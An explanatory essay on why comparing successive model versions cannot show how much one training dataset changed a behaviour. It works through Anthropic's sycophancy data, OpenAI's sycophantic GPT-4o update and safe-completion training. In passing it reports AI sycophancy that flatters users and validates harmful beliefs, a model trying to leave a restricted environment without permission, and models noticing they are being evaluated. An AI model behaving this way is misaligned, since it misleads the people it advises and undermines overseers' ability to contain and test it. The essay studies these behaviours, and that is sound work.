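# Attributing a change in model behaviour to a training dataset when no counterfactual model exists

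## The causal claim and the model that was never trained

Attributing a change in model behaviour to a training dataset means working out how much of the difference between two AI models comes from that dataset. The problem arises when a developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tries to correct a fault in its current model. The developer builds a dataset meant to discourage the fault, adds it to the next model's training data, and tests both models. Suppose the next model shows the fault half as often. The developer does not know whether the dataset caused the improvement, because the new model differs from the old one in many other ways.

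The *target dataset* is the dataset whose effect the developer wants to measure. A model's *behaviour rate* is the share of test cases in which it shows the undesired behaviour, and a *version comparison* is the difference in that rate between two successive released models. To measure the target dataset's effect cleanly, the developer would need the *counterfactual model*, which is the model that the same training would have produced without that dataset, but usually nobody trains it.

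Developers commonly compare model versions when they report on safety. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately in 86% of test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, against 56% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. The company thought this was partly because its newer models were better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. The two percentages cannot confirm that explanation, though it may well be right.

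### How a released model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and writing styles, including the style of people who give bad advice. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant.

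The developer then shapes the assistant in post-training, mostly with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the good answers in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A dataset for supervised fine-tuning therefore contains the desired behaviour itself, whereas one for reinforcement learning may contain only situations, with the answers coming from the model in training and the direction of change from the grader.

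Anthropic describes the training of Claude Opus 4.7 in similar but broader terms. The company pretrained the model on large, diverse datasets, then used "substantial post-training" to align its behaviour with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The training data combined public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. A target dataset is one part of such a mix.

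### Sycophancy in Claude's relationship guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), released on April 30, describes one such dataset, from the diagnosis of a fault to the test of a new model. The fault is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with a person's perspective when it should challenge it. A sycophantic model might tell a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side, or read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because the user asked it to. Cheng (2025) explains that sycophancy matters more in personal advice than in factual questions because unwarranted affirmation can reinforce harmful beliefs and encourage people to act on a selective reading of their own situation.

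Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left roughly 639,000. An automatic classifier found about 38,000 of these in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, rather than asking for information. A second automatic check measured sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under challenge, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic used a Claude model for the grading, so its staff could check only a small subset of the results by hand.

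Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that domain produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It made up 12% of all guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

The company then looked for what set these conversations apart. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but 9% of those without. If those two sycophancy rates held in every domain, the extra six points of pushback would raise the rate on relationships by only about half a percentage point, far less than the gap to be explained. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in this domain or something else contributes.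 Anthropic also cites the fact that Claude hears only one side of the story.

Anthropic built the target dataset in response to this diagnosis. It identified the ways users press Claude into agreement, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. The procedure resembles reinforcement learning, although Anthropic does not explain in the post how the grades were used to update the weights. Leaving out the dataset would therefore mean leaving out both the scenarios and the graded responses.

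Anthropic used this training for two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It is less clear exactly when the data entered each model's training. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a model), an early version was in internal use by February 24, before any of the conversations in the published sample. So either the diagnosis also drew on earlier conversations, or Anthropic added the dataset late in that model's training.

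Anthropic stress-tested the new models to see whether they had improved. It took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then gave the new model part of each conversation as though that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes a frank continuation harder. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) dates from February. Sycophancy also fell across the personal guidance domains overall.

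The halving was measured on a deliberately difficult test, while the 25% describes everyday use, so the result does not mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. The test also consists of conversations in which earlier models had already failed, and selecting conversations this way can distort the size of a measured improvement.

In one of Anthropic's examples of what changed, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different line than Opus, reversed itself after the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is a better answer and the kind the dataset was meant to encourage, but a model that had only become better at using the whole of a long conversation might also give it.

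### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic tested the finished models, but it writes in the study's limitations section that "without a counterfactual we can't make causal claims" about the dataset's part in the improvement. Earlier in the post, the company explains that many things change with each generation of models, which makes it hard to identify the impact of any one change.

Anthropic's announcement on X, *How do people seek guidance from Claude?* (2026), was a thread of short posts, and the post with the main result has a slightly different emphasis. The news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces that post in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shows reduced sycophancy but faces subagent refusals*. It reports the halving, then says that Mythos Preview "cut that in half again" and that the improvement extended across domains, "though this training is one of several causes".

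That phrase is modest, but it is still a causal claim. There are three separate claims in play here, and they need different evidence:

- **The rate fell.** This compares two models that exist. It requires a sound test and enough test cases, and nothing about the cause.
- **The dataset helped.** This compares the new model with the counterfactual model, and holds if the counterfactual model would have been more sycophantic.
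- **The dataset accounts for a given share of the fall.** This requires knowing how much more sycophantic the counterfactual model would have been.

The stress test bears directly on the first claim. The phrase "one of several causes" asserts the second and leaves the third open. The limitations section explicitly gives up the third claim because there is no counterfactual model, but that reason also applies to the second. The study's wording is also inconsistent. Its opening summary says the gains on relationships "generalized" to other domains, which assumes that the relationship data produced them. A change that made the model less sycophantic everywhere would have left the same pattern.

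There are still decent reasons to believe the dataset helped. Anthropic built it to counter this specific behaviour, and training a model towards better-graded responses usually moves its behaviour in the intended direction. But this argument rests on how training generally works, and we can't infer the size of the effect from it. The results for the two new models also suggest that other factors contributed. Anthropic made the data for both models, but Mythos Preview had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.7. Unless the two models received very different amounts of this training, something else must explain most of that gap.

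### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians have a compact way of writing down what is missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a framework that he credits chiefly to work by Donald Rubin from 1974 onwards. Each unit of study has two potential outcomes, one that would occur under the treatment and one that would occur without it. In the present case the unit is the new model's training, the treatment is the inclusion of the target dataset, and the outcome is the behaviour rate on a fixed test. Let

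- Y(1) be the new model's behaviour rate with the dataset, and
- Y(0) be the new model's behaviour rate without it.

The effect of the dataset is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the rate of the behaviour in the released model and Y(0) is the rate in the counterfactual model. A negative number means that the dataset reduced the behaviour. Testing the released model gives an estimate of Y(1), but Y(0) cannot be estimated this way because the counterfactual model does not exist.

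The version comparison uses a third quantity, the older model's rate, in place of Y(0). Adding and subtracting Y(0) shows what this substitution does:

Y(1) − old rate = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − old rate]

The first bracket is the effect of the dataset. The second is the change that would have happened without the dataset, because of everything else the developer did differently. Comparing model versions gives only the sum of the two. Holland derives a similar expression for studies of people, in which the raw difference between treated and untreated groups equals the treatment's effect plus whatever difference the groups would have shown without treatment.

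We can learn little about the parts from their sum. Suppose, for example, that the behaviour rate on some test is 40% for the older model and 20% for the new one.

| Y(0), never observed (invented) | Effect of the dataset | Change from everything else | What the dataset did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 points | +10 points | Outweighed other changes that made the model worse |
| 40% | −20 points | 0 points | Produced the entire fall |
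| 25% | −5 points | −15 points | Produced a quarter of the fall |
| 20% | 0 points | −20 points | Nothing |
| 15% | +5 points | −25 points | Made the model worse |

All five rows fit the same two test results, a fall in the rate from 40% to 20%, but in the last two the dataset did not help at all. More test cases would not show which row is true, because they would only make the estimates of those two rates more precise.

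The notation also helps keep the question narrow. Holland distinguishes the causes of an effect from the effects of a cause, and argues that statistics has more to offer on the second. "Why did sycophancy fall?" is a question of the first kind, and a full answer would have to list everything that mattered. "What did adding this dataset do?" is about a single intervention compared with a definite alternative, the same training without the dataset. For Holland, that alternative is part of the question's meaning, because the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

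### The fundamental problem, and why software is different

It is impossible to observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years under the standard treatment but only one year after a new kind of surgery. If she receives the standard treatment, her doctors will see her live four years but will never learn that she would have lived only one year after the surgery. Better record-keeping would not help, because the second outcome never happens.

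Holland describes two broad strategies for getting around the problem, both of which rely on assumptions. The statistical strategy estimates an average effect instead of an individual one. Some units receive the treatment at random, others do not, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the estimate. The other strategy, which he calls scientific, relies on things staying the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure the switch did it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be much less sure if the light had been flickering on and off all evening.

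Attributing the difference between two model versions to a dataset is an inference of the second type. It treats the older model as a stand-in for the new model without the dataset, which assumes that the second bracket in the equation above is zero. Anthropic itself notes that many things change between generations, which is a good reason to doubt this assumption, because those other changes could also affect the behaviour.

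Joyce's doctors cannot return her to the day before the treatment, but a developer can come close to doing that with a language model if it has kept the code, the data and saved copies of the model from earlier in training. In principle, it could go back to a copy from before the target dataset was introduced, run the rest of the training without that dataset, and put the result through the same test. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points during training, and it also had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, so it has experience producing model variants.

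The personal guidance study includes an example of each kind of missing outcome. Anthropic notes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Nobody can rerun a person's week without the conversation to find out. The study also lacks a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship data, but only because nobody trained one.

Training the counterfactual model would have taken computing hardware and staff time that could go towards the next product, and the developer has no plan to release the result. The amount of retraining depends heavily on when the dataset was introduced. Removing a dataset from pretraining could mean repeating most of the process, whereas removing one from the last part of post-training means repeating only that part. A developer that adds twenty datasets to a new model and wants to know the effect of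 each would need at least twenty further runs. Only the developer can do these runs, because outsiders have neither the snapshots nor the data.

Even a developer who paid to retrain the model without the dataset would not get exactly the comparison that the notation describes. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use potential outcomes to ask how training on a text changes a language model's ability to predict that text. They point out that earlier researchers, who repeatedly trained models with and without an example and averaged the results, had measured a property of the model architecture rather than of any specific model. Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. Starting both runs from one snapshot removes some, but not necessarily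 all, of this variation. An Opus 4.7 retrained without the relationship data would closely resemble the missing model and be a far better stand-in for it than Opus 4.6.

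## What else changes between two model versions

How much a comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 misleads depends on how Anthropic's other changes affected the behaviour rate. In an invented example, an old model shows an undesired behaviour in 24% of test cases, and a new model, trained on a dataset meant to reduce that behaviour, shows it in 12%. The counterfactual model would have shown it in 16%.

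The equation from the previous section splits this fall into the dataset's effect in the new model and the change that would have happened anyway, called the background change from here on:

12% − 24% = (12% − 16%) + (16% − 24%)

−12 points = −4 points + −8 points

The behaviour falls by 12 points between the two versions, but the dataset accounts for only 4 of them. Comparing the versions makes it seem that the dataset halved the behaviour, when it removed only a quarter of what would otherwise have been there.

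This equation holds for any three rates, so it needs no assumption about how training works. A developer who credits the dataset with the whole fall overstates its effect by exactly the background change, here 8 points. Expecting the rate to return to 24% without the dataset, the developer may keep it despite almost any drawbacks. In fact the rate would rise only to 16%, and it would be more useful to find out what produced the other 8 points.

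A *confounder* here is any other change between two versions that also affects the behaviour rate. The background change is the combined effect of all the confounders. In the example, a new base model might have lowered the rate by 5 points and other safety data by 6, while a change in rewards raised it by 3 (these figures are also invented). Real effects may not simply add up, since the effect of one change can depend on the others. A small background change doesn't show that little else changed, because large effects can cancel out.

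### Five confounders and their likely directions

The developer may have started from a new base model (the model produced by pretraining), and a model learns different ways of answering someone who complains about a partner from different documents. The base model probably changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Simon Willison (2026) compared the instructions that Anthropic gives the two models on claude.ai. A line telling Claude who was president of the United States had disappeared, which he attributed to the new model's later knowledge cut-off of January 2026. Opus 4.7 had evidently learned from newer text, either in a fresh pretraining run or in further training of an existing base model. The effect on sycophancy is hard to predict, because newer web text probably contains more criticism of sycophantic chatbots but also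 more text written by chatbots.

Greater capability probably lowers the rate, because a stronger model can make better use of a long conversation and work out what the absent partner might say. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, so the rate could have fallen somewhat without any relationship data.

A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests, which could lower the measured rate without changing its behaviour in ordinary use. In one Anthropic test where another model simulated the results of Claude's actions, Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts, compared with roughly 1% for Opus 4.6. Inconsistencies in the simulation caused most of this. The sycophancy stress test used real conversations, so the problem may be smaller there.

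Other safety data can also affect the behaviour, because developers train a model against many faults at once and data aimed at one fault can change how the model handles similar situations. Training Claude to admit that its code doesn't work might also make it franker about relationships, which would lower the sycophancy rate. Training against a different fault could raise the rate. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but did worse on a "wet blanket" measure of dismissive or discouraging answers, and it thinks the two results may be linked. If they are, training the next model to be more encouraging could bring back some of the sycophancy.

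Changing the rewards, the scores that answers receive during reinforcement learning, can make behaviour better or worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A dataset against sycophancy added in the same update would have had to counteract that effect.

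OpenAI's update also included changes related to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It could plausibly explain how the user ratings might have contributed, but it did not report how much of the effect came from each change.

System prompts differ from the other four confounders because they lie outside the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer can change it without any training, but a test run through the finished product measures the prompt and the weights together. Anthropic's published results on political questions show that the newer of two models can score worse in one setting and better in another. Through the API, which lets developers build Claude into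 their own products, Anthropic adds no instructions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%). On claude.ai, where the system prompt directs Claude to engage even-handedly across viewpoints, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged them more often (60.2% against 52.9%).

A prompt can also shrink a difference without reversing it. On the same set of political questions, Sonnet 5.5 scored 11.7 points higher than Sonnet 5 for even-handedness through the API, but only 3.3 points higher on claude.ai. The older model had more room to improve and gained more from the prompt.

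Several of the prompt changes that Willison found between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could affect relationship guidance. The newer prompt instructs Claude to give concise answers with brief caveats and to attempt a task before asking about minor details. A model that asks fewer questions may be quicker to accept one side of a story. But the prompt also allows Claude to decline to give a one-word answer on a complex issue, which should help when a user demands to hear that their partner is at fault. Anthropic does not specify in its post on personal guidance which system prompt, if any, it used in the stress test. The system prompt is the easiest of the five confounders to remove, since a developer can test both models with the same prompt or with none.

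### Why fixes arrive together

A developer that discovers a serious fault rarely relies on a single remedy, so the other changes often target the same fault as the dataset. If they were unrelated to it, some would raise the fault's rate and others would lower it, and the resulting errors in estimating the dataset's effect might roughly cancel out over many releases.

OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update is a good example. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday night it had edited the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company then announced a longer list of measures:

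- refining its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy
- revising how it collects and uses feedback, with more weight on long-term satisfaction
- building more guardrails for honesty and transparency
- letting more users test models before release
- expanding its evaluations

Suppose OpenAI had also built a dataset of frank answers for the next version, and that version had turned out less sycophantic. Anyone who measured the dataset's effect by comparing the two versions would have included the effects of the new feedback weighting, the new prompt and everything else on the list.

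New evaluations could also lower the rate of sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the April update. It later began adding such tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. A developer that does this will tend to reject sycophantic candidate models and release less sycophantic ones, so its released models would improve even if no one had added training data about sycophancy.

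Anthropic also combines remedies. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, it found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. The company added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt, which partly mitigated the problem, and said it was still exploring how best to respond in such conversations. If a later model comes with both new training data and a revised prompt, a test on claude.ai will measure their combined effect.

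Anthropic tested how often Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of a restricted computer environment without permission, and found attempts in 1.5% of cases. It compared this with the rates of earlier models and concluded that "recent training changes" meant to curb the behaviour had had a strong effect. That may well be right, but the conclusion covers several changes as a group, so it is little help in deciding whether one particular dataset was worth keeping.

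Developers tend to add a dataset alongside other fixes for the same fault, so the fault would often have become less common even without the dataset. Comparing versions is therefore most likely to overstate the dataset's effect when the developer is trying hardest to correct the fault.

### When the comparison hides a real effect

The bias can also make a dataset look less effective than it is. Suppose the old model again shows the behaviour in 24% of cases. A new reward for user approval would have raised this to 30% in the new model, but the dataset keeps it at 24% (these rates are also invented). The comparison shows no change, although the dataset prevented a 6-point increase. A developer who concludes that the dataset failed may remove it, and will not discover its value until the next model turns out worse.

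A deleted instruction can hide an effect in the same way. Willison noticed that the Opus 4.7 prompt no longer told Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the new model no longer overused them. If better training had removed the habit, users would have seen little difference, because the instruction already made the old model avoid those words. A comparison on claude.ai would therefore not show the improvement, but a comparison without system prompts would.

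Something similar could have happened with sycophancy in Opus 4.7. Anthropic's policy experts found that the model accepted benign or professional framings of a request more readily than Opus 4.6 did, which the company traced to the model giving more weight to the user's framing of the current message. The experts were looking at potentially harmful requests, so the finding may not apply to relationship advice. If it does, an Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship data might have been more willing than Opus 4.6 to accept a one-sided account of an argument. In that case, the dataset reduced sycophancy by more than the reported half. The halving is therefore not an upper limit on the dataset's effect, even though accounting for most of the likely confounders would lower the estimate.

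### A controlled pair and a production pair

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) is a rare study from OpenAI that measures the same change in training with both a controlled experiment and a comparison of released models. It examines how a model should respond to potentially dangerous requests. OpenAI had previously taught its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This worked badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, the released model o3 gave detailed specifications for igniting a material used in fireworks when the question sounded technical, but refused when slightly different wording made the same question sound suspicious.

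Safe-completion training focuses on the content of the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets zero reward, however helpful it is. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge answers by whether they would materially help someone do harm.

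The treatment was thus a training method that included new data as only one part, so even a perfect experiment on the whole method would not show what the data alone contributed. The study also compares one kind of safety training with another, so it does not measure the effect of safety training compared with none.

For the controlled pair, Yuan and colleagues trained two models in a setup like that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data were the same. One model received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, so the refusal-trained model comes close to being a counterfactual model. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These released models also differ in architecture, training data and overall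 capability, so o3 is just an earlier version, not a near-counterfactual.

Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit topics. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) without seeing OpenAI's policy, and the researchers counted a rating of 2 or more as safe. Separately, an automatic grader assessed answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts and another 620 on biological risk. Some of the 620 only looked dangerous, so the researchers could check for unnecessary refusals.

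| Measure | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers reviewers rated safe | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Reviewers' average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 to 2.57 | 2.46 to 2.59 |
| Cut in answers reviewers rated clearly unsafe | 33% | 50% |
| Automatic safety score, dual-use prompts | Improved | Improved by 9 points |
| Automatic safety score, malicious prompts | About the same | Improved by 10 points |
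| Automatic safety score, 620 biorisk prompts | About the same | Large improvement |

In the human ratings, safety improved more between the two production models than between the two controlled models. If the method had the same effect in GPT-5 Thinking as in the smaller model, it would account for 3 points of the 5-point rise in the share of safe answers and slightly less than half of the improvement in the average rating. It would account for almost none of the improvement on the biorisk prompts, where the two controlled models were about equally safe. So no fixed correction would turn a production comparison into an estimate of the method's effect, even within a single study.

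The two pairs gave similar results for helpfulness. In the controlled pair, reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. In the production pair, the figures were 56% and 32%. Someone who had seen only the released models would have reached nearly the same conclusion about helpfulness as from the experiment. If the method worked equally well in both settings, though, they would have been much too optimistic about safety on the biorisk prompts.

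In a shorter post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI concludes that the training "substantially improves both safety and helpfulness". The post mentions the controlled experiments, but its charts compare only o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled experiments support a safety benefit on dual-use prompts, but the size of the benefit can't be read from the charts, because they combine the effect of the training with the effects of everything else that changed between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

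### Confounding, or a larger effect in a stronger model

The gap between the pairs may have arisen because other changes made GPT-5 Thinking safer, in which case the production comparison overstates what the method did. Or the method may work better in a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues suggest this second explanation, writing that safe-completion training seems especially well suited to models like GPT-5. This is plausible because the method requires difficult judgments. To write a useful partial answer about a virus, a model has to identify which details would help someone cause harm, and a smaller model may be unable to.

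The share of safe answers rose by 5 points between the two production models. The method could have contributed 3 of those points and the other changes 2, or the method could have contributed all 5. It could even have contributed 7, if GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training would have been 2 points less safe than o3. This last case is plausible because a more capable model can give more usable detail when it wrongly complies.

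About three-quarters of the difference between the two gains comes from the refusal-trained baselines. The average rating was 2.46 for o3 and 2.51 for the smaller refusal-trained model, while the two safe-completion models scored 2.57 and 2.59. The stronger safe-completion model was therefore hardly any safer than the weaker one. The method could have had a much larger effect in GPT-5 Thinking only if refusal training would have worked about as badly in that model as it did in o3. That may be the case, but neither pair of models tests it.

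The results on malicious prompts favour confounding. Safe-completion training addresses a weakness of refusal training on ambiguous requests, but refusal training was already effective against openly malicious ones. As expected, safety in the controlled pair improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on malicious ones. The production pair, however, improved by about as much on malicious prompts as on dual-use prompts, which other changes in GPT-5 Thinking would easily explain. This evidence is weakened by the automatic classifier's tendency to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Part of the improvement on "malicious" prompts may therefore be an improvement on ambiguous ones.

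The biorisk prompts don't help much to choose between the two readings. A stronger model might recognise dangerous biological detail better and so benefit more from the method, but other training differences could also have made its answers on biology safer. So many things differed between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking that confounding probably explains at least some of the gap, and the method may also have worked better in the stronger model. To separate the two, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5 Thinking with a version of the same model that had refusal training instead, and the study reports no such model.

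## What "how much the dataset contributed" can mean

In the running example, the old model shows the undesired behaviour in 24% of test cases, the new model in 12%, and the counterfactual model in 16%. Compared with the counterfactual model, the dataset contributed 4 points of the 12-point drop. Suppose the developer had also trained the old model again with the dataset and none of the other changes, and this model had shown the behaviour in 14% of cases (another invented rate). By that comparison, the dataset removed 10 points. Both figures are correct, but the first is the dataset's effect when the other changes are also made, and the second is its effect without them.

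A study's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Lesci and colleagues divide causal estimation into three steps: defining the estimand, stating the assumptions that would allow it to be worked out from observable data, and choosing a procedure for calculating it. A developer who asks only how much the dataset contributed hasn't yet defined an estimand.

### Why the order of the changes matters

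Call everything that goes into training a model, apart from the target dataset, its recipe. The example now has two recipes, each with and without the dataset:

| | Without the dataset | With the dataset | Points removed by the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 24% | 14% | 10 |
| New recipe | 16% | 12% | 4 |
| Points removed by the other changes | 8 | 2 | |

How much of the drop from 24% to 12% is credited to the dataset depends on the order in which the changes are added. If the dataset is added first, it removes 10 points and the other changes remove 2. If the other changes come first, they remove 8 points and the dataset removes 4. Neither order is the true one, because the developer made all the changes together in a single new model.

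One compromise is to average the contributions from the two orders, which gives the dataset 7 points and the other changes 5. This average is the *Shapley value*, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it.

| How the developer measures the contributions | Dataset | Other changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset added first | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Dataset added last | 4 | 8 | 12 |
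| Shapley average | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Each added alone to the old recipe | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Each removed alone from the new model | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The last two rows don't add up to 12 because of an *interaction*, meaning that the dataset's effect depends on what else is in the training. Here the dataset and the other changes have overlapping effects. Either would remove the same 6 points, so adding each one alone counts those points twice, and removing each one alone does not count them at all. A developer who dropped both would see the rate go back up by 12 points, although the separate removal effects of 4 and 2 add up to only 6.

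Part of the gap between 10 and 4 arises because the new recipe leaves fewer bad answers for the dataset to fix. But the dataset removes about 42% of the bad answers under the old recipe. If it did the same under the new one, the rate would fall from 16% to about 9%, not to 12%. The overlap therefore appears whether the developer measures the reduction in percentage points or as a share of bad answers.

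Overlap of this kind is likely when several parts of the training teach similar things. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) derives an approximate formula for how much a single training example affects the finished model. In this formula, an example loses influence when later examples push the weights in a similar direction. For instance, an early text about quantum computing matters less if the model is later trained on many more texts on the subject. Similarly, Anthropic's relationship data would probably matter less if the recipe also included a lot of general training in frank feedback. Later data can also amplify the effect of earlier data.

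### A suspected interaction in GPT-4o

OpenAI suspects that changes which had looked beneficial individually combined to make the GPT-4o update sycophantic. It typically tests many small adjustments to the training process independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch.

The mechanism it proposes, a weakened main reward, could well produce an interaction. A small push towards agreeable answers might do little harm while the main reward is strong, but much more once other changes have weakened it.

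OpenAI first said, on April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, in what it called an "early assessment", it said that several changes had acted together to cause the sycophancy. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Each change looked beneficial, but this is weak evidence of an interaction because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Even the combined model did well in most of its evaluations and in a small trial with users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Tests that missed the problem in the combined model could easily have missed smaller increases from the individual changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that three changes together raised sycophancy from 10% to 22%. OpenAI's account would be compatible with each change adding 4 points by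 itself, with no interaction, but also with each adding only 1 point by itself and the other 9 appearing only in combination.

To find out, OpenAI could have given one sycophancy test to the old model, the combined model, and three models with one change each. If the three separate increases added up to the combined one, the result would not require an interaction to explain it. If they added up to much less, the changes must have reinforced each other. OpenAI may already have had the single-change models from its earlier testing, so this might have required no new training. Finding out which changes interacted would take three more models, one for each pair, making eight in total. Each further change in the update would double that number, unless OpenAI kept that change the same in all the models. The company's account includes no such comparison.

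### Matching the estimand to the decision

A developer deciding whether the released model needed the dataset should look at the effect of removing it from the final model's training data, which is 4 points in the example. The same figure is relevant to whether to keep paying for the data.

Another team may want to know whether the dataset would help in its own model, which has none of the other improvements. If its recipe resembles the old one, the 10-point effect of adding the dataset to the old recipe is the better guide. A dataset can be nearly redundant in the model it was built for and still be very useful in another.

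Anthropic used its relationship training in both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and the removal effect could differ between them. If the rest of Mythos Preview's training had already eliminated most of the sycophancy, the relationship training might have contributed much less there than in Opus 4.7. A claim about its contribution therefore has to be about a specific model.

Shapley shares are designed instead for dividing credit or money. Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) considers valuing each source of data by how much performance would drop without it, but rejects this because it fails the paper's conditions for a fair valuation. Removal effects could seem unfair. If two suppliers provide datasets that do exactly the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so neither supplier would receive anything. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) describes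 the alternative in terms of people handing over their data in a random order. Each person gets credit for what their data adds to the data already collected, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the total gain, so they can be used to divide a fixed sum.

They are less useful for deciding what to train on. The dataset's share in the example is 7 points, but no model in the table gets 7 points better or worse when the developer adds or removes the dataset. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) likewise cautions that a piece of data's contribution does not generally equal its score in every combination with other data.

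The share also depends on how the developer counts the other changes. Suppose they consist of two fixes, and either fix alone would achieve as much as both together. If the developer lists the fixes separately, the rates in the example stay the same, but there are now three changes and six possible orders. The dataset comes first in a third of those orders instead of half, so its Shapley share falls from 7 points to 6.

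Calculating exact shares quickly becomes impractical as the number of datasets grows. The example needs four models, but twenty datasets have more than a million combinations, each of which would need its own model. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves a shortcut for cases with many datasets, where one dataset's share depends mainly on its relative size and on how far it differs from the rest in ways that affect performance. The proof assumes that performance depends only on the mix of data and changes smoothly with it, so it leaves out the order in which a model sees its data, which matters for language models trained in stages.

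### Deleting the dataset or replacing it

A developer who has settled on the removal effect still has to define removal. OpenAI faced a version of this problem when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins habitually. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the habit declined in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired a personality setting called "Nerdy". GPT-5.5 never launched with that setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training it before finding the root cause. To fix the training, the company removed a reward that favoured goblins and filtered the creature words out of the data. Removing the setting from the product and removing the reward from training were different interventions with different results.

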